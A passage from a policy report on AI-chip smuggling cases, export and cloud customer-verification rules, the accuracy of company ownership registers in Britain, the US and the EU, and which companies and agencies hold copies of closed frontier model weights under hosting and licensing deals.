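Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, ordered Nvidia chips for customers in China. Two of the four people charged in the case owned and controlled it, according to Fortune's (2025) report on the indictment. Despite its name, the company never did any real estate business, and the group used falsified documents and fake contracts to send chips through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. A correct ownership report would have given a seller two names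 that probably meant nothing to them, so asking why a real estate company needed the chips would have been more useful.

The Justice Department describes another case that involved far more money. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The manufacturer's staff had to approve each allocation, and they relied on documents that the defendants and the buyer's executives had prepared. The buyer was a real company and the lie was about where the servers would end up, so this was a failure of custody information that the buyer's ownership records could not have fixed.

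The chip maker sometimes checks buyers too. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes how the chip maker's employees became suspicious of an order for 232 servers worth $61.8 million, and the server company froze the order and refunded the deposit. The check stopped that order, but trying again required only another company name and another signed form. One of the defendants then allegedly asked the same server company for 500 chips on behalf of a different firm in Thailand, with a certificate naming that firm as the end user.

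On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added an accusation that the head of a Chinese electronics company diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The US Commerce Department had already announced that shipments of advanced chips to five countries would need licences, except for companies headquartered in the United States. This exception gives smugglers a new reason to find a buyer that appears to be American.

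### Ownership tests in AI companies' sales terms

Developers that sell access to a closed model face a similar question about their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies whose ownership puts them under the control of a country where it does not offer its products, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. Because the test refers to headquarters, a Chinese group cannot avoid it by registering its parent in the Cayman Islands. The broader wording on control might also cover a variable interest entity, in which the parent owns no shares.

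The announcement doesn't set out how to establish who owns a customer. Anthropic later said that it enforces its rules by using detection systems and working with partners to find and ban accounts, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. The same article reports that some Chinese companies still bought access to Claude through Microsoft's cloud service, using foreign subsidiaries. An ownership check could have stopped those purchases if Microsoft had made one or passed the details to Anthropic. The article also reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reimbursed engineers who took out personal subscriptions and disguised their location. An ownership check would not have stopped them, because the customer on record was an individual.

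OpenAI and Google had less reason to investigate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, reported that both confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists the three parent companies as having alleged links to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal and nobody needed to uncover a hidden owner. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI said it had cut off API access for Alibaba-affiliated users the month before.

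### The 50 per cent rule for exports

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive some or all American exports. For years a listing did not cover separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a listed firm could set up a new one and keep buying through it until officials noticed and listed that too. In September 2025 the department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed firms. The rule would probably also apply to copies of closed weights, since many listed firms need a licence for every item subject to the export regulations.

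The rule tests each link in the ownership chain separately and adds up the stakes of different listed owners. The Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives an example in which two listed companies own 35 and 15 per cent of Company C, which owns half of Company D. The rule covers both C and D, even though multiplying the stakes along the chain gives the listed companies only 25 per cent of D. It would also cover Varga's chain if Varga were a listed party.

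If a listed firm cut its stake in a company to 49 per cent, the company would fall outside the automatic restriction. Commerce treats a large minority stake, shared board members or other signs of control as a warning that requires further inquiry, and would presumably treat a variable interest entity the same way. Nominees are a more serious problem because the rule adds up only the stakes of listed owners, and the nominees' names are not on the list.

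Exporters must check ownership themselves, using commercial databases, public records and information from the buyer. They are strictly liable, so an honest mistake is no defence. If an exporter knows that a listed firm owns part of a buyer but not how much, it must find out, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping. This requirement applies only if the exporter already knows about the listed firm. Commerce acknowledged that reliable ownership data is scarce in some countries.

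The rule applied for six weeks before Commerce suspended it on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Until then, a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company is outside the list unless Commerce has listed it by name. Even in force, the rule would not have covered the Singapore subsidiaries based on the Pentagon list, because that is not one of the lists it extends.

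### Cloud customers and resellers

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them, so the 2023 executive order also included a plan to identify the customers of American cloud providers. Providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks, and to make sure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign customers. The order's text in the Federal Register defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens a cloud account to provide the service to a third party.

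A proposal Commerce published in January 2024 would have required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25 per cent or exercised substantial control. Varga's 21.6 per cent would fall below the ownership threshold if the provider multiplied the stakes in the chain. Varga would meet the control test, but the provider would have to discover the chain first, and most of its evidence would come from the customer.

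A reseller would have checked its own customers. Much like the incorporation agents in the experiment, it would have been a business abroad whose income depends on accepting the customer. The agents' record suggests that the result would have depended on whether anyone audited the resellers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that companies also build models into their own tools, so a check on direct logins misses people who reach the model through those tools.

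Commerce had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although the revocation left in place a January 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers. A Chinese company could also try to stay under the November 2026 chip rule's threshold of about 760 H100 chips by renting 300 through each of three newly formed companies. The data centre operator would know to add the rentals together only if it knew who owned all three.

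## How accurate are registers of company owners?

A cloud company that suspects three customers share an owner would normally start with a government register of company owners, as would an official checking a developer's disclosure statement. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that 52 per cent of the countries it had assessed had the laws needed to identify the people behind companies, but only 9 per cent were getting effective results. The British, American and European registers help explain the gap.

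### Britain's public register

Since 2016 most British companies have had to name their "people with significant control" to Companies House, the national company registry, which publishes the names online. The term covers anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence by other means.

For the first eight years, almost nobody checked the entries. Until March 2024, Companies House had to accept any properly completed form and could not routinely question or reject suspicious filings. In 2018 a court fined a businessman who had set up a company in Vince Cable's name, while Cable was business secretary, to show how easy it was. The government described this as the first successful prosecution for filing false company information.

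Because the register was public, outsiders could audit it. *The Companies We Keep*, a 2018 analysis of the data by the campaign group Global Witness, found more than 335,000 companies that declared no owner, about 4,000 owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them.

Some of these entries were probably correct. If four friends each own exactly 25 per cent of a company, none of them is over the threshold, so the company can truthfully report having no person with significant control. A parent can also give shares to a baby. Global Witness could pick out entries that looked odd, but a false entry naming a plausible adult with an ordinary address looks the same as a true one. This kind of audit therefore cannot be used to estimate how many entries are false.

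### Identity checks since November 2025

Britain began requiring identity checks for company directors and owners on 18 November 2025. A new company cannot register until its directors have proved who they are, through a government login service or an authorised agent, and its owners must do the same within 14 days. Existing directors and owners had to comply over the following year. According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), about 90 per cent of live companies have complied, and the registry has verified more than 12 million appointments. The checks also led to over 75,000 corrections to personal data and revealed 14,000 wrong addresses for people with significant control.

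*Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives a more exact count. On 11 November, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual confirmation statement, and another 11.4 per cent were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

Owners have been slower than directors to confirm their identity. At the end of June, 55 per cent of directors had done so but only 42 per cent of people with significant control, according to Geary (2026) in *Millions of directors still unverified*. ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* also singles out this group as a problem. Part of the reason may be that someone who is both a director and an owner has to submit a personal code once for each role, and can easily forget the second.

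The November figure may also make the register look better than it is. Only owners who are also directors have a deadline tied to the confirmation statement. Owners who are not directors have a separate deadline, and Companies House's headline figures do not show how many of them have verified their identities. Lind, the retired shipowner behind Tern Labs, is one such owner.

Companies House now penalises people who ignore reminders to verify their identity, and the Insolvency Service announced its first prosecutions in September in *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). The registry also plans to mark the public entries of people who miss the deadline. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification*, it has postponed checks on people who file documents on a company's behalf until November 2026 at the earliest, so that it can check directors and owners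 first.

An identity check shows that a listed owner is a real person with that name, but not that they own the shares, so a nominee with a valid passport would pass. The checks should still remove invented owners and people whose names someone else has used, and an investigator who doubts an entry now has a real person to question.

### Foreign companies that own British property

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Britain added a register for foreign companies that own land there. From August 2022 these companies had to name their beneficial owners, and a regulated British agent had to verify the information before filing. These rules were stricter than those for British companies at the time.

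In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Advani, Poux, Powell-Smith and Summers matched the UK's new Register of Overseas Entities against land records for about 152,000 properties held by foreign companies. They could not find essential information about the owners of 71 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of these gaps resulted from the way the government had designed the scheme, and only a small part from companies that had broken the law by not filing. Trusts were the biggest reason, because companies had to give Companies House the details of a trust but the public could not see them. Since August 2025 people have been able to apply for that information.

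A member of the public could have found the real owners of at most the remaining 29 per cent of properties, since some of the published names may have been wrong.

### The American database

The United States tried a closed register under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. Companies had to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, about everyone who owned at least 25 per cent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. They had to give each person's name, date of birth, address and identity document number, with an image of the document. Deliberately filing false information could lead to two years in prison.

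American companies are formed under state law, and there is no federal list of them. FinCEN is therefore "unable to identify every entity" that had to report its owners, according to the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file. Less than two months before the main deadline of 1 January 2025, it had received 6.5 million reports, according to The Tax Adviser's *BOI update*. A court then blocked the requirement in December 2024.

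By March 2026 the database held about 16.4 million reports, according to *Illicit Finance* (2026) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. That is about half the number of companies originally covered, 32.5 million. The figure is a poor measure of willingness to comply, because court orders kept suspending the deadline and the Treasury then stopped enforcing it against American companies. Some of the reports may also be updates to earlier ones.

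Nobody measured how many of the reports were true. FinCEN's software could reject a duplicate report for the same company, but the bureau had no routine way to confirm that the person named was the owner. Congress had told the inspector general to collect complaints about the accuracy of the data. Over four years the office received more than 20,000 emails, of which 84 were relevant. It sorted the complaints in those into ten categories, such as fraudulent solicitations, website faults and confusing deadlines, but none of the categories was for tips about false owners. The reports were confidential, so an outsider who knew a company's real owner could not see that it had named someone else.

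Investigators had only begun to use FinCEN's data on company owners. Leddy's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* cites nearly 1,700 searches by four agencies up to late October 2024. GAO found that searches fell sharply that month and mostly stayed low afterwards. Two of the six agencies in the pilot programme later gave up their access, and the FBI's expired in February 2026. FinCEN had planned to give state police and banks access in later stages, which it had not reached.

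In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, and all American owners of foreign companies, from ownership reporting. A final rule published on 14 August 2026 made both exemptions permanent. Foreign companies that register to do business in a state must still report, but only their foreign owners. Because the exemption depends on where a company was formed, a foreign citizen who owns a Delaware company has nothing to file.

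GAO estimates that about 124,000 companies must still report, while Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, put the number at about 20,000. Foreign companies have filed about 15,000 reports, which might represent an eighth or three-quarters of the companies required to report, depending on which estimate is right.

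FinCEN will also delete existing information about domestic companies and about anyone it reasonably believes to be American, for instance because the report contains a US passport. It will do this in a single sweep of the database. It won't confirm individual deletions but will post a notice when it has finished, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). Information that FinCEN receives more than 180 days after the rule's publication will stay in the database.

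### Treasury's reasons and the critics' reply

The exemption is lawful only if the reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to law enforcement and national security agencies. The U.S. Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* argues that the rule relieves millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden "without compromising our national security". FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, had conceded to a House subcommittee in September 2025 that criminals can still use domestic shell companies, but she said investigators had other sources, above all the ownership details banks collect when a company opens an account. Eighty-seven members of Congress had asked FinCEN to destroy the existing data to protect owners' privacy.

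The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for ownership transparency, says filing took a small business ten minutes, or twenty at most, according to American Banker's *CTA rollback takes away key AML tool for banks*. That is a small burden for one company, but at twenty minutes each, 32.5 million companies would spend nearly eleven million hours filing.

The argument about usefulness is weaker. Six agencies had tried the database for less than two years, and most of the companies required to file had not done so when the courts intervened. Bank records are a partial substitute at best, because they are spread over thousands of banks and a company that only holds shares may never open an American account. FinCEN has also acknowledged that the law requires it to revise the bank rule to fit the narrower reporting rule.

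State company records do not reliably identify owners either, because most states ask for the names of officers, directors or managers, who may not be the owners (GAO, *Corporate Transparency*, 2026). GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to address the risks from the exemption, but the Treasury disagreed. In June 2026 the OECD asked the United States to make accurate, up-to-date ownership information available, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026).

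On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), their complaint says that the exemption covers more than 99.9 per cent of the companies originally required to report and amounts to repealing the act. They also want to stop the deletion, which they say breaks federal record-keeping rules. The act requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company ceases to exist.

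The Treasury relies on its statutory power to exempt classes of companies. Weissinger and McClanahan (2026), in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, expect the case to depend on whether that power extends to the main group Congress meant to regulate, a question on which courts no longer have to defer to the agency. They add that a later administration could restore the reporting duty on its own. It could not recover deleted names, however, and would have to ask some 32 million companies for them again. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

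### Europe after the 2022 ruling

A 2015 European Union directive let authorities, banks and people who could show a legitimate interest see registers of company owners. A 2018 directive opened the registers to everyone, but the Court of Justice struck down that provision on 22 November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg. The court held that making owners' details public interfered with their privacy more than was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their public registers within days, and other countries followed.

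The closures made outside audits like Global Witness's much harder. In 2021, while Luxembourg's register was still open, Transparency International and its partners used a copy to show that about four in five of the country's private investment funds had declared no beneficial owner. Many of these funds may have complied with the law, since a fund with many small investors may have no one who owns more than 25 per cent. But funds also own large stakes in AI companies, so a register may reveal little about some of those companies' shareholders.

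EU laws adopted in 2024 restore access to the registers for journalists, campaign groups, academics and others with a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering. A register must normally answer an application within 12 working days, and an approval lasts three years. Member states had until July 2026 to apply these access rules. The laws also give the registers' staff power to inspect company premises, and from July 2027 they apply one definition of ownership across the EU. That definition treats control separately from the percentage found by multiplying stakes along a chain of companies, so it would cover Varga's chain of majority stakes in Tern Labs.

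Slovakia had already gone further for firms that sell to the state or receive public money. Since 2017 they have had to register their owners through a lawyer, notary, bank, auditor or tax adviser, who verifies the information and can be fined if it is wrong. If a court has reason to doubt an entry, the company has to prove it is right. In 2018 Transparency International found Andrej Babiš, then the Czech prime minister, listed in this register as a beneficial owner of companies in the Agrofert group, although he had moved his Agrofert shares into trusts the year before. The Slovak verifier had looked at who was behind the trusts.

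### Did disclosure change what owners did?

Even an inaccurate register can affect people if they expect someone to read it. The clearest tests come from property purchases. In 2016 FinCEN began ordering title insurers in Manhattan and Miami to identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a company buying an expensive home without a mortgage. It later extended the orders to a dozen metropolitan areas and lowered the price threshold to $300,000. Because the orders took effect in different counties at different times, economists could compare purchases in covered counties with those elsewhere.

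*Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) reported that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70 per cent after the orders took effect. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) found little or no effect. The second result fits better with how the orders worked. The insurer reported the owner to a confidential database, nobody had to verify the name, and the sale went through whatever the report contained, so a buyer with something to hide had little reason to stop buying.

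The reports did have some value to investigators. FinCEN said in 2017 that about 30 per cent of the transactions they covered involved someone whom a bank or other firm had already reported for suspicious activity. FinCEN got this figure by comparing the names with other records, so it does not depend on buyers changing their behaviour. A nationwide version of the rule took effect on 1 March 2026, but a Texas court has since struck it down, according to Dinsmore's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*.

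The same three researchers then studied the British register of foreign property owners in *The End of Londongrad?* (2023). They compared purchases by companies from tax havens, whose owners had the most secrecy to lose, with purchases by companies from elsewhere. Purchases by tax-haven companies fell substantially after the government brought in the law. The comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all foreign buyers equally, such as higher interest rates, but only part of the effect of the sanctions on Russia that began at the same time. Some buyers may also have bought in their own names or through a British company instead.

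The British scheme differed from the American orders mainly in its enforcement. A foreign company that has not registered cannot become the legal owner of British land, and a note on the title prevents those that already own land from selling or mortgaging it without a registration number. The Land Registry applies these restrictions to every transaction, so the penalty for not filing does not depend on an investigation. But it checks only whether the company has filed, so a company that gave a false name for its owner would still pass if its registration number was valid.

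### Five ways a register can fail

The failures in these records fall into five groups.

| Failure | Example | Importance for a few dozen AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-filing | FinCEN had received about a fifth of the expected reports two months before the deadline | Low |
| False filing | The British company registered in Vince Cable's name | Moderate, mostly among investors |
| Out-of-date filing | After March 2025, 16 million American reports that nobody had to correct | Moderate |
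| Legal exemption | Trusts behind British property; American companies since 2025 | High |
| Lack of access | EU registers after 2022; state police and banks in the American scheme | High when tracing a chain of owners |

Companies failing to file would matter little for a register of frontier developers. It is the main problem for a register of millions of small firms, because the registrar doesn't know who is missing. But only a few dozen companies train models near the frontier, and they announce them publicly, so an official could quickly list them and contact any that hadn't filed. A company that acquired a model without having trained one could be missed, but the ownership rules for developers don't apply to it.

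Legal exemptions matter much more. Even before the rollback, the Corporate Transparency Act excluded companies with more than 20 full-time American employees and more than $5 million in receipts, on the theory that the government already knew enough about them. Nearly every large American AI developer would have qualified, so the database would not have shown who owned them, though it could have shown who owned a small Delaware company with a 12 per cent stake in one of them. New York's disclosure statement covers the developers themselves but has the gaps described earlier, and the British property study suggests that lawful omissions can greatly outnumber illegal ones.

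False filing would probably occur one or more steps above the developer. The founders of a well-known AI company are famous, so checking their passports would add nothing. A regulator should worry more about an obscure investment vehicle with seven per cent of the shares. A company can have at most twenty direct shareholders with five per cent or more, so thirty developers could have no more than 600 between them at any one time, and probably have far fewer. Companies House, by comparison, has verified 12 million appointments. For 600 shareholders, an office could ask for the share purchase agreement, find out where the money came from and interview whoever signed. It could also make a law firm or auditor liable for each answer, as Slovakia does.

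Filings can also be out of date. AI companies raise money often, so a year-old statement might miss a large new shareholder. New York's duty to update should catch most of these changes, and officials can follow announcements of funding rounds. They are less likely to hear about a sale further up the ownership chain. If Alder, a company two steps above Tern Labs, is sold privately in another country, Tern's directors may not know.

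To trace such a sale, an official needs access to other registers at home and abroad. Suppose Birch, the company directly above Tern Labs, is British and Alder is a Delaware company. An official in Albany could look up Birch on the Companies House website without permission. Birch should have named Varga there, because Varga holds a majority of Alder. If Alder were directly above Tern instead, with Birch above Alder, the official would find no owner's name in Delaware's public filings and no current report at FinCEN.

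## Who holds copies of a closed model under licences and hosting deals?

An official who found Varga at the top of the chain would know who could direct Tern Labs, but not which other companies had copies of its model. Developers of closed models routinely give copies to other organisations, either to reach those organisations' customers or to use their computers. The contracts almost always stay secret, so most public evidence comes from technical documentation, press releases and news reports.

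### Models on other companies' clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from Anthropic and other developers through its Bedrock service, which runs the models on Amazon's machines. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate deployment account that the developer cannot access. AWS presents this as a protection for customers, since it stops Anthropic from reading what they type into Claude. It also means that Anthropic has to rely on AWS to tell it how many copies of its model the account holds, and to delete them.

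According to Amazon's technical documentation, there is one such account per developer in each region (a cluster of data centres). The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts, and copies the developer's software into them once the developer delivers it. A model that runs in ten regions is therefore stored in at least ten places, and a popular one will be on many machines in each.

Customers can add to the number of copies. When a hospital, for example, pays to train a model further on its own documents, AWS creates a private copy for it. The hospital can have AWS encrypt this copy with a key the hospital controls, and AWS then needs a standing permission, called a grant, to use the key. If the hospital withdrew the grant, AWS could no longer run the copy. The hospital can therefore disable the copy even though it never receives the files, while the developer that owns the original model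 can neither obtain the files nor disable them.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. It tells customers that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure data centres, separately from services that OpenAI runs itself, such as ChatGPT. Google sells Claude as a managed service on its cloud, alongside its own Gemini models.

However, a company can sell access to a model without holding it. When Microsoft began selling Claude in November 2025, the deal covered billing and access, and the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, according to Anthropic's documentation. A company that rents out the computers a model runs on can also hold a copy without selling access to it. According to AlgeriaTech, Claude runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with further capacity linked to SpaceX.

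Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and plans to set up its own data centres. Those data centres might eventually reduce the number of outside companies with copies of its models, though a developer that wants customers on Amazon's cloud would probably still leave a copy there.

The terms that set out what the host may do with the weights are secret. Amazon and Microsoft explain in detail what happens to customers' data but say much less about which of their employees can access an unencrypted model. Some newer chips can run a model without letting the host read it, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes, but customers of ordinary cloud services usually can't tell whether the host uses this feature.

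### Copies in customers' own buildings

Some customers will not send their data to an outside cloud, so Google lets them run Gemini in their own buildings. Google Cloud announced in April 2025 that it would offer the model through Google Distributed Cloud, an on-site system that ranges from a single server to hundreds of racks. The launch that August covered Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and gave customers audit logs of their AI workloads, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google named a few customers at the time, including Singapore's government technology agency, but it has no duty to name the rest.

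Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes a version that stays connected to the internet. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the chip encrypts so that the customer's administrators can use the model but not read it. The machines must also keep sending Google proof, over the internet, that they are running the approved software. Google Cloud warns that if this signal stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the machines shut down until it resumes. A customer therefore has Gemini on its own premises but cannot run it for an hour without Google's continuing agreement.

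Google's overview refers to customers' "own hardware", whereas Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers to "dedicated Google-managed hardware". Both could be true if the bank buys the servers and Google manages them. An official compiling a custody record would still have to decide whether to list the bank or Google as the holder.

The other version is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Google cannot receive a regular signal from it or switch it off remotely, so it has to rely on protections built in beforehand, on visits and on the contract. Customers may also get the system through another company. Cirrascale, a cloud firm, markets Gemini on Google's system to businesses and public bodies, in both connected and air-gapped forms. In such a deal, Google would own the model, Cirrascale might look after the servers, and a government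 department might be their only user.

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Apple's own private servers. If Apple received Gemini weights and adapted them, it holds a modified copy of a competitor's model. The companies did not say whether Google handed over the weights, who may inspect any copies Apple holds, or whether Apple must delete them when the deal ends.

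### The copy at Los Alamos

The clearest public case of a government body holding the weights of a closed frontier model is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 the laboratory announced an agreement to "install" OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, which it would then move to a secure, classified network. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the project and that researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by 28 August 2025 Venado was on the classified network and running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model.

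A computer on a classified network cannot pass its users' questions to OpenAI's public servers, so the weights must be inside the government's network. OpenAI presumably still owns them. The laboratory stores them on a government-owned machine, in a facility that the contractor Triad National Security runs for the Department of Energy. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published who holds the keys, which administrators can reach the files, what Microsoft does there, or what happened to the o3 files if a newer model replaced them. The physical security is probably better than at most companies, but OpenAI would have to rely on the laboratory's word about any copies.

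OpenAI, by contrast, describes its agreement with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, as a cloud-only deployment. It says it runs the safety software and does not put models on edge devices, meaning equipment in the field. OpenAI argues that this lets it check for itself that the department respects the agreement's limits. The company whose cloud runs the model has a copy, but on this description the department can use the model without receiving a copy to keep.

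| Arrangement | Owner | Who stores the weights | Who holds the keys | Who could copy them | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic | Amazon | Probably Amazon; the customer for some tuned models | Amazon staff with sufficient access | The contract, staff access, number of copies |
| OpenAI models on Azure | OpenAI | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft staff with sufficient access | Most of the contract, number of copies |
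| Gemini on a customer's premises, connected | Google | The customer | Google, through the hardware check | The customer can copy the encrypted files only | Most customers' names |
| Gemini on a customer's premises, air-gapped | Google | The customer or a firm such as Cirrascale | Unclear | Unclear | Most customers' names, how Google audits copies |
| Gemini-based models at Apple | Google; Apple may own its changes | Apple, if it received weights | Probably Apple | Probably Apple | The contract, whether weights moved |
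| o3 at Los Alamos | OpenAI | The laboratory | Unclear | Probably cleared administrators | The contract, keys, rules on deletion |

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Hosting usually ends when one side stops paying, but a licence can give a company much longer-lasting rights. The owner still owns the model but promises not to sue the licensee for using it, sometimes for many years and in ways the owner cannot later forbid.

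Microsoft has the best-known licence of this kind, which covers OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products normally reach Azure first, but OpenAI can now sell all of them through any cloud company. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a cap and regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

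The phrase "models and products" leaves unclear whether Microsoft is entitled to the weights. The companies were more specific in October 2025, when they announced an earlier version of the deal. Under that version, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential development methods, would end in 2030 at the latest. Research included the weights of models meant only for internal use but not those of commercial models, so Microsoft's rights to the commercial weights ran to 2032. The April summary does not repeat or withdraw these terms. Readers would need the contract to know whether Microsoft can demand the files of a new model, train it further, or keep its copies after 2032.

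Since the change in April, OpenAI's models could spread to more companies, because each cloud that runs a model needs a copy of it. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI chose AWS in February 2026 as the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Google had agreed to run some of OpenAI's services in summer 2025.

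An ownership report would show very little of this. Microsoft also has a 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, so New York's disclosure statement should name it as a beneficial owner. But the stake did not change when the licence stopped being exclusive. If Microsoft sold all its shares tomorrow, it would drop off New York's list of owners after five years but keep the licence until 2032. New York requires a developer to renew its statement when a model changes owner, and a licence does not change the owner.

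A shareholder list alone does not show which investors have copies of a model. Anthropic's backers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon and Google host Claude, but a sovereign wealth fund can own a valuable stake in Anthropic without having a copy.

Competition authorities look beyond shareholdings, but still found Microsoft's position hard to classify. After more than a year of review, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of its commercial policy. The authority therefore concluded that it had no merger to investigate.

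### Licensing the model and hiring the staff

Since 2024, large technology firms have used licences to get much of what they would get from buying a start-up. In March of that year Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. In June Amazon licensed Adept's models and some of its datasets and hired its founders. In August Google licensed Character.AI's language-model technology and rehired its two founders, for a reported $2.7 billion.

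Microsoft had invested in Inflection in 2023, and the licence did not require it to buy more shares, so the deal required no new entry in Inflection's share register. Inflection still legally owned its models, but Microsoft had permission to use them and employed most of the people who knew how to train and run them. Character.AI reportedly used much of Google's money to buy out its investors. Its share register would then have shown that several shareholders had left, but would not have listed Google as a new one.

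The register can also point to the wrong company. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf. An ownership record would correctly show Cognition as the buyer but would omit Google's licence.

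Large firms may prefer this structure because a licence is faster than a merger and may attract less scrutiny. But in September 2024 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, because the team and the rights to use its technology together amounted to a business. It then cleared the deal because it considered Inflection a weak competitor. The authority could treat the deal as a merger because its legal test concerns what moved between the companies, including employees and licences, which a shareholder register does not record.

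The announcements of these deals generally mention technology or intellectual property, not weight files. Microsoft, Amazon and Google probably received weights, since a model licence is of little use without them, but a start-up could instead have run the model for the licensee or supplied only code. A licence also adds more people who could leak a copy, as an employee of one of Mistral's early customers did in 2024.

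### Does the US government receive weights before release?

Governments have recently become possible holders of the newest models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that invites developers to show their most capable models to the government early. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing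 requirement.

The June order refers throughout to "access" and never to weights. President Biden's 2023 order used the phrase "model weights", so the omission may be deliberate. The June order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. A rural hospital is not going to run a frontier model on its own computers, so "access" there must at least include using a model that someone else runs. But rules on insider risk would make sense whether an agency stores a copy or only sends questions.

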